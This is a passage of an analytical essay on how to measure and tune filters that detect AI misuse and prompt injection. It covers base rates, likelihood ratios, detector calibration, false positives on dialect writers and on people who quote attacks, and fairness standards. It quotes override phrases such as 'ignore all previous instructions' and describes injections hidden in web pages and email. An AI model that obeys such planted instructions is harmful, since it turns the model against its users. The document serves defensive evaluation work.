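Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. In January, Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans for the previous half-year. Without the total number of accounts, these counts don't give a rate. The eightfold rise could reflect more abuse, more accounts, stricter rules or better detection.

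The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how common attack messages are. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists reasons for a ban that don't involve attacks, including opening an account from an unsupported location. A banned account may also have sent only one harmful message among thousands of harmless ones, and setting a filter's threshold requires the base rate for messages.

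Appeals data can give a distorted error rate because people choose whether to appeal. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is 10.6% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. The lower figure would be the error rate if everyone wrongly banned had appealed and won, and the higher figure would be the error rate if the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned. Neither assumption is plausible, because some innocent people don't bother to appeal and a scammer with a disposable account has little reason to. The true rate is probably somewhere between the two, provided that Anthropic usually decides appeals correctly.

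The success rate of appeals has also risen to 10.6%. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic overturned about 1,500 bans after 36,000 appeals, or 4%, according to its *Platform Security* (2025). The rise could mean that Anthropic's bans became less accurate, that different people appealed, or that the reviewers became more lenient.

### What a refusal rate can and can't show

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives something closer to a rate. The researchers built filters to stop people from using Anthropic's Claude models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In December 2025 they ran their final version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in shadow mode, which normally means that the software records its decisions without acting on them. This version would have refused 0.05% of queries. The three other versions they compared had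 refusal rates between 0.036% and 0.073%.

The final version has two stages. A first check that uses little computing time sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second, more intensive check, which decides whether to refuse. Only about one in 110 of the exchanges sent on is refused. The first check can act on weaker evidence because a false alarm there only wastes some computing time, while one at the second stage denies a user an answer.

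Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the research for general readers, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused. The difference matters for estimating precision, because the refused queries may include real attacks. They are linked by

refusal rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × FPR

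The paper supplies the refusal rate, but the other three quantities are unknown for real traffic. Suppose the filter detects 80% of real attacks. Each row in this table would then produce 500 refusals per million queries:

| Base rate | Attacks refused | Legitimate queries refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,600 | 500 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 420 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 492 | 1.6% |
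| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | about 499 | 0.16% |

So a refusal rate of 0.05% is compatible with a filter that is always right and with one that is almost always wrong. But the FPR can't be much above 0.05%, because every false positive is a refusal. With a detection rate of 80%, the LR of a refusal is then at least 1,600, about forty times the pooled LR of rare wording in the worked case. The base rate can't be above 1 in 1,600 if the filter catches 80% of attacks, but it could be as high as 1 in 200 if the filter catches only 10%.

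An average over all traffic also hides differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, got refusals on nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions it put to Claude Fable 5, and on about 35% of the long agent tasks in another set of tests. These results come from a later model with different filters, and test questions are harder than everyday ones. But they illustrate how a filter could affect few queries overall and still stop most of a biologist's work.

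### Why the base rate is hard to measure

An operator could estimate the base rate by having people read a random sample of messages. In the worked case, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten attacks, though chance could easily make that five or eighteen. The readers' mistakes would distort the estimate more. If they wrongly classified one legitimate message in 1,000 as an attack, they would add about 100 false attacks to the ten real ones and make the base rate look eleven times as high as it is.

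Checking only flagged messages takes far less work and gives a good estimate of precision, but it leaves out every attack the filter misses. In the worked case, an operator who did this would find 80 attacks per million messages instead of 100. If attackers then learned to avoid rare wording, so that only 5% of attacks contained it, the operator would find 5. The apparent base rate would fall by 94% while the real one stayed the same. An operator who trusted the apparent rate would raise the threshold when the filter was already missing 95% of attacks.

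The filter can distort the count in the other direction too. An attacker who is refused may try thirty variations of the request, which adds thirty attacks to a count of messages but only one person to a count of attackers. Legitimate users also reword their questions after a refusal, and each new attempt may produce another false flag.

Finally, text correctly identified as an attack may not come from the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. If somebody has hidden malicious instructions in a web page, the attack may show up in the traffic of its target, an innocent person who asked the chatbot to summarise the page.

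Because the base rate is so uncertain, calculating the threshold for a range of base rates is safer than relying on a single estimate. If a block is worthwhile at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 but not at 1 in 100,000, and the operator can't tell which is closer to the truth, a response that disrupts legitimate users less is probably the better choice.

### How many harmless texts a test needs

A low FPR is itself hard to prove. Suppose an operator tests a filter on n harmless texts and it flags none of them. If the true FPR is f and the texts are independent, the probability of this result is

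(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nf)

To rule out an FPR of f or more with 95% confidence, the operator needs this probability to be at most 5%. That requires n × f to be at least ln 20, which is about 3, so

n ≈ 3 / f

Under the rule of three, it takes about 300 harmless texts without a flag to show that a false positive rate is below 1%, and about 300,000 to show that it is below Axelsson's 1 in 100,000.

A single false flag raises the required number of texts from 300,000 to about 470,000, and two raise it to about 630,000. A filter that only just meets the standard will probably fail the test. To have an 80% chance of getting through 300,000 texts without a false flag, a filter needs a true FPR of about 1 in 1.3 million.

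Published tests are usually much smaller. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but this only shows that its false positive rate is below about 0.4%. It caught 76.3% of hijacked sessions, so if one session in 10,000 is an attack, its precision could be anywhere from about 2% to 100%. The first version of Anthropic's filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

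The operator has to repeat the test for every style that needs protection. A random sample of 300,000 messages from the worked case would contain about 15,000 in the minority style. If the filter flagged none of the 300,000, the operator could claim an FPR below 1 in 100,000 overall, but only below 1 in 5,000 for minority-style messages. Supporting the 1 in 100,000 claim for the minority style would require 300,000 messages in that style, which means collecting six million messages from random traffic.

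Real traffic also contains attacks, so somebody has to read each flagged message and decide whether it is harmless. In the worked case, a random sample of 300,000 messages would include about 30 attacks, and the filter should flag 24 of them. The texts should come from many writers, because one person's messages are probably not independent. If the sample differs from the messages people really send, as Dolly's curated instructions differed from real users' prompts, a larger sample will not correct the error.

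Finding a large problem takes much less work than proving there is none. The filter in the worked case flags 20% of legitimate minority-style messages, so a test on 100 of them would produce about 20 false flags. Even a test on 15 would produce at least one false flag about 96% of the time.

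## Trained detectors, context and a second look

A rarity score doesn't estimate how probable a text is among attackers, which the likelihood ratio (LR) requires. A classifier trained on both attacks and ordinary text can estimate the ratio. For each text, it outputs a number s between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the text is an attack.

That probability applies to the training data, where attacks are usually far more common than in real traffic. If t is the share of attacks in the training data, Bayes' rule in its odds form gives

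s / (1 − s) = LR × t / (1 − t)

and solving for the LR gives

LR = s / (1 − s) × (1 − t) / t

Suppose an operator trains a classifier on 1,000 attacks and 9,000 legitimate messages, so t is 0.1. An output of 0.9 then means an LR of 9 × 9 = 81. On a service where one message in 10,000 is an attack, a message with that output has about a 0.8% chance of being an attack, not 90%. If half the training messages had been attacks, the same output would mean an LR of only 9.

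Many detectors flag any text they score above 0.5. When half the training data are attacks, that threshold flags every text with an LR above 1, but the cost rule required an LR of about 10 in the worked case.

The conversion works only if s is accurate as a probability. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) proves that the classifier with the smallest possible squared error outputs exactly the right s, but real classifiers fall short of this. *A Guide to Constraining Effective Field Theories with Machine Learning* (2018), a physics paper, warns that a classifier can separate two classes well even if its output is not an accurate probability, as long as that output rises with the LR. An operator can correct for this by measuring the LR separately for each band of outputs, as with bands of perplexity.

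Small errors in a detector's output matter most near 1. With t at 0.5, outputs of 0.90 and 0.99 correspond to LRs of 9 and 99. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors for prompt injection, which is text meant to override an AI system's instructions. About half their training data were attacks. Their most accurate detector, built on the small language model DeBERTa, was overconfident, and the best correction roughly halved the logarithm of its odds. This correction lowers an output of 0.99 to about 0.91 and the LR from 99 to about 10.

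*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) computes the ratio more directly. Its guard model, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of a prompt's tokens and estimates their probability twice, once assuming the prompt is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The score is the difference between the logarithms of the two estimates, which approximates the log LR. To turn the score into a probability, the paper assumes that half of all prompts are unsafe. Across seven test collections, these probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average, the smallest error among 13 guard models. The error was 15 points on a collection of harmless prompts, where any probability above zero is too high.

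### What a classifier inherits from its training sample

A classifier learns about legitimate writers only from those in its sample. In the worked case, if all the legitimate training messages were in the majority style, an accurate classifier would give rare wording an LR of 0.80 / 0.01 = 80, but the correct figure for a minority-style message is 4. Training on attacks does not fix this, because the error is in the denominator, which is the rate of rare wording in legitimate messages.

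Adding minority-style messages in their true proportion would bring the estimate to the pooled figure of 41. An operator who can label the styles could instead train one classifier to distinguish attacks, majority-style messages and minority-style messages. *A Unified Framework for Multi-distribution Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) derives the conversion for any number of classes. With equal amounts of each class in the training data, the outputs for rare wording would be about 0.792, 0.0099 and 0.198, respectively. Dividing the output for attacks by each of the others would give the right LRs, 80 for the majority style and 4 for the minority style.

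PIDS-Bench shows how much the LR of a flag can depend on which legitimate writers are used for comparison. Shire and Kim calculate that the DeBERTa detector would have a precision of 7.0% on ordinary prompts if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, which implies an LR of about 75. But the detector flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related topics, taken from three public collections. Even if it caught every attack, a flag would have an LR of only about 3 among people who write such prompts.

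The false positive rate (FPR) also varied with the source of the prompts. It was 37.0% for LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 18.3% for OpenAssistant and 4.7% for Dolly. OpenAssistant and Dolly both contributed to the training data, while LMSYS did not. The detector may do better on writing that resembles its harmless training examples, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly had a lower FPR than OpenAssistant despite contributing fewer training prompts. Prompts phrased as commands, such as those that assign the chatbot a role, also had higher FPRs within a single source.

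Another difference between the training samples may have misled the detector. Shire and Kim had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite every harmless training prompt, while about half of the attacks came from public datasets. A classifier could partly learn to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style and treat its absence as suspicious. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) discusses a similar problem with images, where a classifier can rely on noise that reveals which sample an image came from and so estimate the ratio badly.

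Adding harmless examples helped only with prompts like the ones added. Shire and Kim retrained the DeBERTa detector with 419 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. Its false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on a separate test set of such prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the 872 prompts from public collections. They did not try adding prompts that resembled the 872. The balanced retraining of image filters on dialect prompts worked much better, but in that case the same model had written both the added prompts and the test prompts.

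### Words that attacks have in common

Wording that is common in attacks is a different signal from rare wording. "Ignore all previous instructions" uses ordinary words in a predictable order, so a perplexity filter would probably pass it, while a detector trained on prompt injections would probably flag it. The filter would probably flag a botanist's list of Latin names, which the detector would probably pass. A trained detector can therefore catch fluent attacks that a perplexity filter misses, but it makes different mistakes.

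One of Shire and Kim's detectors adds up weights for each word and pair of words, so they could see which terms counted as evidence of an attack. Words with large weights included "disregard", "guidelines", "directives" and "instructions". Of the 872 harmless prompts, 198 (22.7%) contained terms of this kind, and the detector wrongly flagged 46.2% of all 872. The terms would be less common in ordinary traffic, because Shire and Kim had selected prompts on topics such as security and instructions.

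The detector gave two harmless requests scores of 0.717 and 0.850. The first asks why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky in a legal research tool, and the second asks for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. Both writers are trying to prevent attacks. Because the detector's training gave attacks and harmless prompts equal total weight, t is effectively 0.5 and the LRs are about 2.5 and 5.7. That is weak evidence, but a cut-off of 0.5 flags both requests.

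A simple list of suspicious phrases did even worse on such writers. It matched 3.5% of attacks and no ordinary harmless prompts, so a match was strong evidence of an attack in ordinary traffic. But it also matched 22.9% of a larger set of 1,472 difficult harmless prompts. The likelihood ratio for attacks versus these difficult prompts is about 0.15, so when the choice is between the two, a match is evidence that the prompt is harmless.

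Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, report that inserting a single trigger word, one that often appears in attacks, raised refusals of harmless prompts by 40% to 50%. Their detailed results are more mixed. Here are the shares of harmless prompts that five guard models flagged:

| Guard model | Standard prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts without them |
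|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Only ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard show increases of 40 to 50 percentage points, on prompts that each contained three trigger words. The standard prompts were a different collection, so other differences may have contributed. A better test is to remove the trigger words from the same prompts. This lowered ProtectAIv2's rate by 30 points but LakeraGuard's by only 11, so most of LakeraGuard's increase must have come from something else in the prompts.

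The position of text in a prompt can matter as well as its vocabulary. Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in each prompt to a version of Llama 3 trained to resist injections. The model refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. They suggest that the attacks in its training data usually came late in the prompt.

### Detectors with no errors on NotInject

NotInject is a collection of 339 harmless prompts with one, two or three trigger words each. Any flag is a false positive. Lek and colleagues tested eight guard models on it, including these four:

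| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Granite | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

So a trained detector doesn't have to react to these words. By the rule of three, no flags in 339 prompts means a false positive rate below about 0.9% on prompts of this kind. That bound may not hold for other kinds of prompts. LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless prompts in another collection, which includes questions like "how to kill a mosquito".

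NotInject contains no attacks, so a perfect score on it doesn't give an LR either. The guards that Lek and colleagues tested look for harmful content in general, and some may have passed the NotInject prompts because they don't look for injections. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tested detectors on harmless prompts with trigger words and on attacks without obvious ones, set in applications such as shopping and travel. One detector, Fmops, flagged none of the harmless prompts and none of the attacks. PromptGuard flagged every attack, but in four of the six applications it also flagged every harmless prompt, so its flags there had an LR of 1.

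InjecGuard, which had wrongly flagged about 13% of NotInject, flagged 99.1% of the harmless prompts for a stock-market assistant and only 0.16% of the attacks. Its LR was about 0.002. The test's design could explain this reversal, because the harmless prompts contained the words that the attacks avoided. Swapped labels could also produce a result this close to perfectly backwards, but Kholkar and Ahuja don't discuss that possibility.

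GPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot model asked to judge the prompts, did much better, with likelihood ratios of roughly 7 to 33 depending on the application, but it had an advantage because it had also helped write the prompts. Kholkar and Ahuja then trained their own detectors on prompts from three of the applications. The detectors made almost no errors on those applications, but they wrongly flagged about 21% of the prompts in NotInject.

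### Innocent people who write like attackers

Some people have to repeat the words of an attack for legitimate reasons. A researcher collects injections to test a defence, a teacher shows a class what phishing looks like, and a victim pastes a threatening message into a police report. Philosophers distinguish using a phrase, as when somebody writes "send me your password", from mentioning it, as when somebody warns a colleague about an email that contains it.

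*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) is about classifiers that mistake people's replies for hate when those people quote hateful remarks to oppose them. Facebook's guidelines advise such people on how to write so that the platform doesn't mislabel them. But quotation doesn't explain every such flag. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) measured the toxicity of replies to hateful comments, then removed block quotations and replaced common slurs. The scores barely changed, apparently because few of the replies had repeated hateful language.

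Website owners also write instructions aimed at other people's AI systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found many defensive ones. Some tell AI systems not to train on a page or reuse personal details. Others ask any AI that reads a form to include a certain word in its answer, which exposes automated sign-ups. A few tell the AI to contact an outside address, as an instruction to steal data might.

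Suppose a service sees the same scam message 250 times, 200 times from scammers and 50 times from victims and teachers who are passing it on. Based on the wording alone, each copy has an 80% chance of coming from a scammer. If 45 of the innocent copies went to the service's fraud team, and scammers never write there, the service can clear those 45. Each of the remaining 205 copies then has a 98% chance of coming from a scammer.

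### Evidence about purpose

Besides the wording, the evidence includes who receives the message, what it asks for and what the sender does next. A request for a bank transfer to a new account is more suspicious when it goes to hundreds of strangers than when it goes to one long-standing customer. If the recipient asks to confirm by phone, a real supplier can usually agree, but a scammer has a reason to refuse.

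The operator of an AI email agent can also look at what a message makes the agent do. An email that makes the agent send private files to an unknown address is suspicious however politely it is worded. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from a public contest in which people tried to attack an email assistant. The labels record whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether the attack got past the defences, whether the assistant called a tool, and whether the destination and content were what the attacker wanted.

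Only 0.8% of the entries in the contest's first phase and 0.3% in the second succeeded completely, so the absence of harm is weak evidence that a message is innocent. Even a working attack doesn't prove its author meant harm, because the people who wrote the successful entries were taking part in a contest.

A stated purpose is easy to fake. If a filter exempted messages that begin "for a security course", attackers could add those words, just as they can remove rare words. A verified university account or a long history of ordinary use is harder to imitate. Rewording a request after a refusal is weak evidence, because legitimate users do it too. Each of these signals has its own likelihood ratio, which an operator has to measure as it does for wording.

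### Multiplying likelihood ratios

When two signals A and B both appear, the LR for the pair is

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B given A)

The last factor is the probability of B among attacks that show A, divided by its probability among legitimate messages that show A. If the signals are independent within each group, meaning that A doesn't change the probability of B, this factor equals the LR of B.

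In the worked case, rare wording has a pooled LR of 41 and leaves a message with a 0.41% chance of being an attack. Suppose 50% of attacks and 0.1% of legitimate messages ask for payment to an account that other victims have reported, whatever their wording. This signal has an LR of 500. For a message with both signals,

posterior odds = 41 × 500 / 9,999 ≈ 2.05

which is a probability of about 67%. Among the messages that the wording filter flags, the reported account appears in 40 attacks and about 20 legitimate messages.

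Suppose the operator adds a second detector that reads the same text. It flags 90% of the attacks with rare wording and 50% of the legitimate messages with rare wording, so its LR, given the first flag, is only 1.8. Both detectors flag 72 attacks and 9,749 legitimate messages, so a message that both flag has about a 0.7% chance of being an attack.

An operator might not notice how little the second detector adds. If it also flags 90% of the other attacks but only 0.5% of legitimate messages with ordinary wording, its overall FPR is about 1.5% and its LR on its own is about 61. Multiplying 61 by 41, as if the detectors were independent, would give a probability of about 20%. The correct probability is nearly thirty times lower, because most of the second detector's false positives are messages the first one already flagged.

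Flagging a prompt when any one of several detectors flags it catches more attacks, but the detectors' false positives also add up. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), for example, adding one more detector to an existing set raised false positives on NotInject from 3 to 13 of the 339 prompts.

### A second look at flagged messages

Many services use a low-compute filter to choose which messages get a more careful check by a person or a larger model. Anthropic's two-stage filter for dangerous requests works this way. The second check can help a lot if it uses new information or takes into account something in the text that the filter missed. But if it relies on the same dialect features as the filter, it will tend to confirm the filter's mistakes.

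The average of 50% in the example above can hide this. Suppose the second detector flags 10% of the legitimate majority-style messages that have rare wording and 88% of the minority-style ones:

| | Majority style | Minority style |
|---|---|---|
| False flags from the wording filter | 9,499 | 9,999 |
| False flags left after the second detector | 950 | 8,799 |
| LR of the second flag | 9 | 1.02 |
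| Chance of an attack after the first flag | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Chance of an attack after both flags | 6.7% | 0.04% |

The second detector clears most of the wrongly flagged majority-style messages, so minority-style writers' share of the false flags rises from about 51% to about 90%. When the second detector also flags a minority-style message, its agreement adds almost no evidence, although it may look convincing to whoever decides what to do.

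Detectors built differently can still make the same mistakes. On the 872 harmless prompts in PIDS-Bench, the detector that adds up word weights flagged 46.2%, and another built on a small language model, DistilBERT, flagged 46.1%. The share flagged by both would be about 21% if their mistakes were independent and about 46% if they reacted to the same prompts. Shire and Kim publish each detector's rate but not this overlap, which an operator would need when choosing a second detector.

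A human reviewer who finds a dialect suspicious for the same reasons as the filter adds little evidence, and one who sees the filter's score first may count the same wording twice. A reviewer who recognises the dialect can correct the mistake, as Sap and colleagues' annotators seem to have done when they knew a tweet's likely dialect.

An operator could therefore ask reviewers to judge the message before they see the score, and give them evidence that the filter didn't use, such as the recipient or the account's history. To test whether the review helps, the operator needs legitimate messages that the filter has flagged, sorted by style. In the example, 100 such messages in each style would easily reveal the problem, since the second detector would flag about 10 in the majority style and about 88 in the minority style.

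## Whether the unequal false positives are unfair

In the worked case, the filter is twenty times as likely to flag a legitimate message in the minority style as one in the majority style. Whether that is unfair depends on what a fair filter must achieve, and the best-known dispute about this concerns criminal courts.

Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to be rearrested. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The program's makers replied that black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. The philosopher Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, explains that both claims were true but relied on different standards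 of fairness.

### Three standards for a filter

ProPublica's standard is equal error rates. A filter meets it if it flags the same share of legitimate messages and misses the same share of attacks in every group.

The makers of COMPAS appealed to calibration. Scores are calibrated between groups if messages with the same score are equally likely to be attacks, whichever group they come from. For a filter that only flags or passes messages, calibration requires flags to have the same precision in each group and passes to be equally reliable.

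The third standard is a single threshold. The operator estimates the probability that each message is an attack and applies the same cut-off to everyone. The operator chooses that cut-off by weighing the harm from false flags against the harm from missed attacks. Error rates may then differ between groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how the first two standards conflict. Suppose a group sends N messages and its base rate is p. The filter catches p × N × detection rate attacks. For every attack it catches, it makes (1 − precision) / precision false flags. Dividing the number of false flags by the number of legitimate messages, (1 − p) × N, gives

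FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

By Bayes' rule, if two groups have the same precision and detection rate, their false positive rates (FPRs) must be in the same proportion as their prior odds. In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. With equal precision and detection rates, the FPR for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times as high as for white defendants.

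When groups have different base rates, equal error rates leave precision unequal, so a positive prediction is correct more often for one group than for another. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with invented figures for people on parole. An algorithm makes errors on 40% of those who reoffend and 40% of those who don't, among both women and men. Half of the women reoffend, and 60% of the women it predicts will reoffend do so. Two thirds of the men reoffend, and 75% of the men it predicts will reoffend do so.

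### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that can take any value from 0 to 1. They consider three conditions:

- within each group, a share s of the messages with score s are attacks
- legitimate messages have the same average score in both groups
- attacks have the same average score in both groups

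Suppose a group sends N messages, of which μ are attacks. If the scores are calibrated, they must add up to μ. With x as the average score of legitimate messages and y as the average score of attacks,

(N − μ)x + μy = μ

and therefore

x = μ / (N − μ) × (1 − y)

The fraction μ / (N − μ) is the group's prior odds. If two groups have different prior odds but the same x and y, the equation can hold for both only if y is 1 and x is 0, meaning every attack scores 1 and every legitimate message scores 0. Without this perfect prediction, the groups can have the same x and y only if their base rates are equal.

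The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to human judges as well as software. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that scores can approximately meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

### Equal base rates in the worked case

The worked case falls under the exception for equal base rates, yet the filter fails both standards:

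| | Majority style | Minority style |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 1% | 20% |
| Precision | 0.79% | 0.04% |

With equal base rates and equal detection rates, Chouldechova's identity implies that the false positive rates are equal exactly when the precisions are. An operator therefore can't defend this filter by saying that no filter can meet every fairness standard at once. The disparity arises because rare wording is much weaker evidence of malicious intent in minority-style messages, with a likelihood ratio (LR) of 4 instead of 80.

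However, the theorem doesn't imply that a useful filter can meet all three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues show that equal base rates are enough to meet them by giving everyone the same score. In the worked case, every message would score 1 in 10,000, which would meet all three conditions but wouldn't help find attacks.

A yes-or-no filter can do a little better and still have equal rates. If it randomly flags ordinary majority-style messages, as described earlier, and ignores about 5% of majority-style messages with rare wording, both groups have a detection rate of 80%, an FPR of 20% and a precision of 0.04%. Minority-style writers gain nothing from this. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) find the same kind of solution for groups with unequal base rates. They show that calibration is then compatible with equalising only one measure of error, and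 that the best way to equalise it is to withhold information about randomly chosen members of the group that the software predicts better. They call their findings unsettling, because many people would object to being chosen at random not to have their case considered properly.

Scores that take style into account improve things for minority-style writers directly. Here are the average scores of legitimate messages if each score is the probability of an attack:

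| Scores based on | Majority style | Minority style |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 0.006% | 0.083% |
| Wording and style | 0.0099% | 0.0100% |

If the score uses only wording, legitimate minority-style messages score about fourteen times as high on average as legitimate majority-style ones. Including style in the score removes almost all of this difference. It also calibrates the scores within each group, because a minority-style message with rare wording now scores 0.04% instead of 0.41%. The remaining inequality is among attacks, which average 0.64% in the majority style and 0.03% in the minority style, so people who receive minority-style messages may have less protection.

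### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. His example is a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. In the first section, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section, 2 of them by mistake, and 20 Bs in the second, 4 of them by mistake. So 80% of the Bs in each section are correct, but 10% of the papers that deserved an A in the first section got a B, compared with 40% in the second.

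Filbert, a student in the second section, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that the procedure was unfair to his section. Long thinks that Filbert can complain about the mistake, but not about his section, and generalises this into an argument:

1. A higher FPR in their own group gives people no reason to wish they belonged to the other group.
2. If an inequality gives people no such reason, they can't complain that it makes the procedure unfair.
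3. If nobody in a group can make that complaint, the inequality isn't enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

He concludes that an unequal FPR is not enough to make a procedure unfair to a group.

Whether the difference is unfair largely depends on whether Filbert has reason to prefer the first section. Long measures his risk by the share of B grades that are mistakes, which is 20% in both sections. But his risk before grading can also be measured by how often papers as good as his get a B, which is 10% in the first section and 40% in the second. If the papers in his section were closer to the borderline, his paper would have received the same grade in either section, and Long would be right. The example doesn't establish whether they were. Its numbers also imply that 90% of the A grades in the first section are correct but only 60% of those in the second, so the grades are not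 equally reliable overall.

The argument's first premise is hard to accept in the filter's case. A legitimate writer with a minority style has an obvious reason to want a style in which the filter flags one message in 100 instead of one in five. Long could reply that this reason comes from the unequal precision and not from the false positive rate. That may be right, but it doesn't help the operator, because Long also considers poor calibration unfair and both inequalities are present in the worked case.

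His other argument is that equalising FPRs can require absurd changes. Suppose officials used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. A false positive would then be a payment to somebody who didn't need it, and equalising the FPRs would mean setting a higher bar for black defendants. Long thinks fairness gives no reason to do this. Similarly, if a flag brought the sender free help from a member of staff, lowering the minority's FPR from 20% to 1% would take help away from the minority. These examples make a strong case against requiring equal FPRs as a general rule, but they don't settle whether a large gap is a useful warning sign when a flag is a burden.

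Long accepts that unequal false positive rates can be unfair. A gap between groups may reveal poor calibration, and a high rate can do additional harm to a community as the errors accumulate and other people draw damaging conclusions from it. If one message in five triggers a check, speakers of a dialect may stop using it online, and employers may come to regard the dialect as suspicious. Such harms make each false flag worse, which on Long's view would justify a higher threshold for that group.

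### Whether calibration is a requirement

Long's argument for calibration starts with a case in which errors harm everyone equally. A fair procedure then requires the same probability before it acts against anyone. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants, and judges who don't know this detain everyone with an 8. The judges then detain black defendants on weaker evidence, just as if they had openly chosen a lower threshold for black defendants.

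The wording-only filter in effect applies a lower threshold to minority-style writers than its operator chose. Suppose the operator intends to stop messages with at least a 0.1% chance of being attacks. The filter assigns every message with rare wording a 0.41% chance, so it stops minority-style messages whose actual chance is 0.04%.

In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) answer that it depends on the context. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination and use the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's account of it. Roughly, treating people worse because they belong to a socially salient group is discrimination if that type of treatment leaves the group worse off. Loi and Heitz describe a recommendation system that discriminates because its poorly calibrated scores leave one group worse off. In another example, a decision-maker's scores are also poorly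 calibrated but leave no group worse off, because the false positive and false negative rates are the same for each group.

That excuse doesn't apply to the worked case, because its FPRs are far from equal. But the definition distinguishes between groups that the filter treats alike. A dialect community is usually socially salient, while botanists who write in Latin names are probably not. Under this definition, flagging both groups at the same rate might discriminate only against the dialect speakers, although the botanists could still complain that the filter is inaccurate.

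Calibration also does not guarantee fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, imagine a bank that scores loan applicants only by their neighbourhood. If black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated. But the bank can refuse nearly all black applicants who live in poorer areas by ignoring the incomes and credit histories that show many of them are creditworthy. This resembles redlining, an illegal practice in American banking.

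A calibrated filter could have the same fault. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 90% of attacks and 2% of legitimate messages contain a link to a new website, independently of wording and style. A minority-style message with rare wording has a 0.04% chance of being an attack on average. The chance is about 1.8% if it contains such a link and about 0.004% if it doesn't. An operator who never checks links can give all these messages a score of 0.04%, which is correct for the group as a whole, even though those with the link are more than 400 times as likely to be attacks as those without it. Testing the filter's calibration wouldn't reveal that the operator had ignored useful evidence.

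### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer a single threshold. They reason that if errors do the same harm to everyone and the estimated probabilities are accurate, the threshold that balances these harms gives the best decision in each case. Using different thresholds to equalise error rates would treat equally risky people differently and increase the total harm.

In their Broward County example, they assume that the best threshold for detaining a defendant is a 25% risk of violent crime. Equalising the FPRs would require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (They give these figures for the opposite groups, but the rest of the passage makes sense only this way round.) The court would then jail some white defendants whose risk it considers acceptable and release some high-risk black defendants. If victims mostly come from the same community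 as offenders, black residents would bear much of the harm from those releases.

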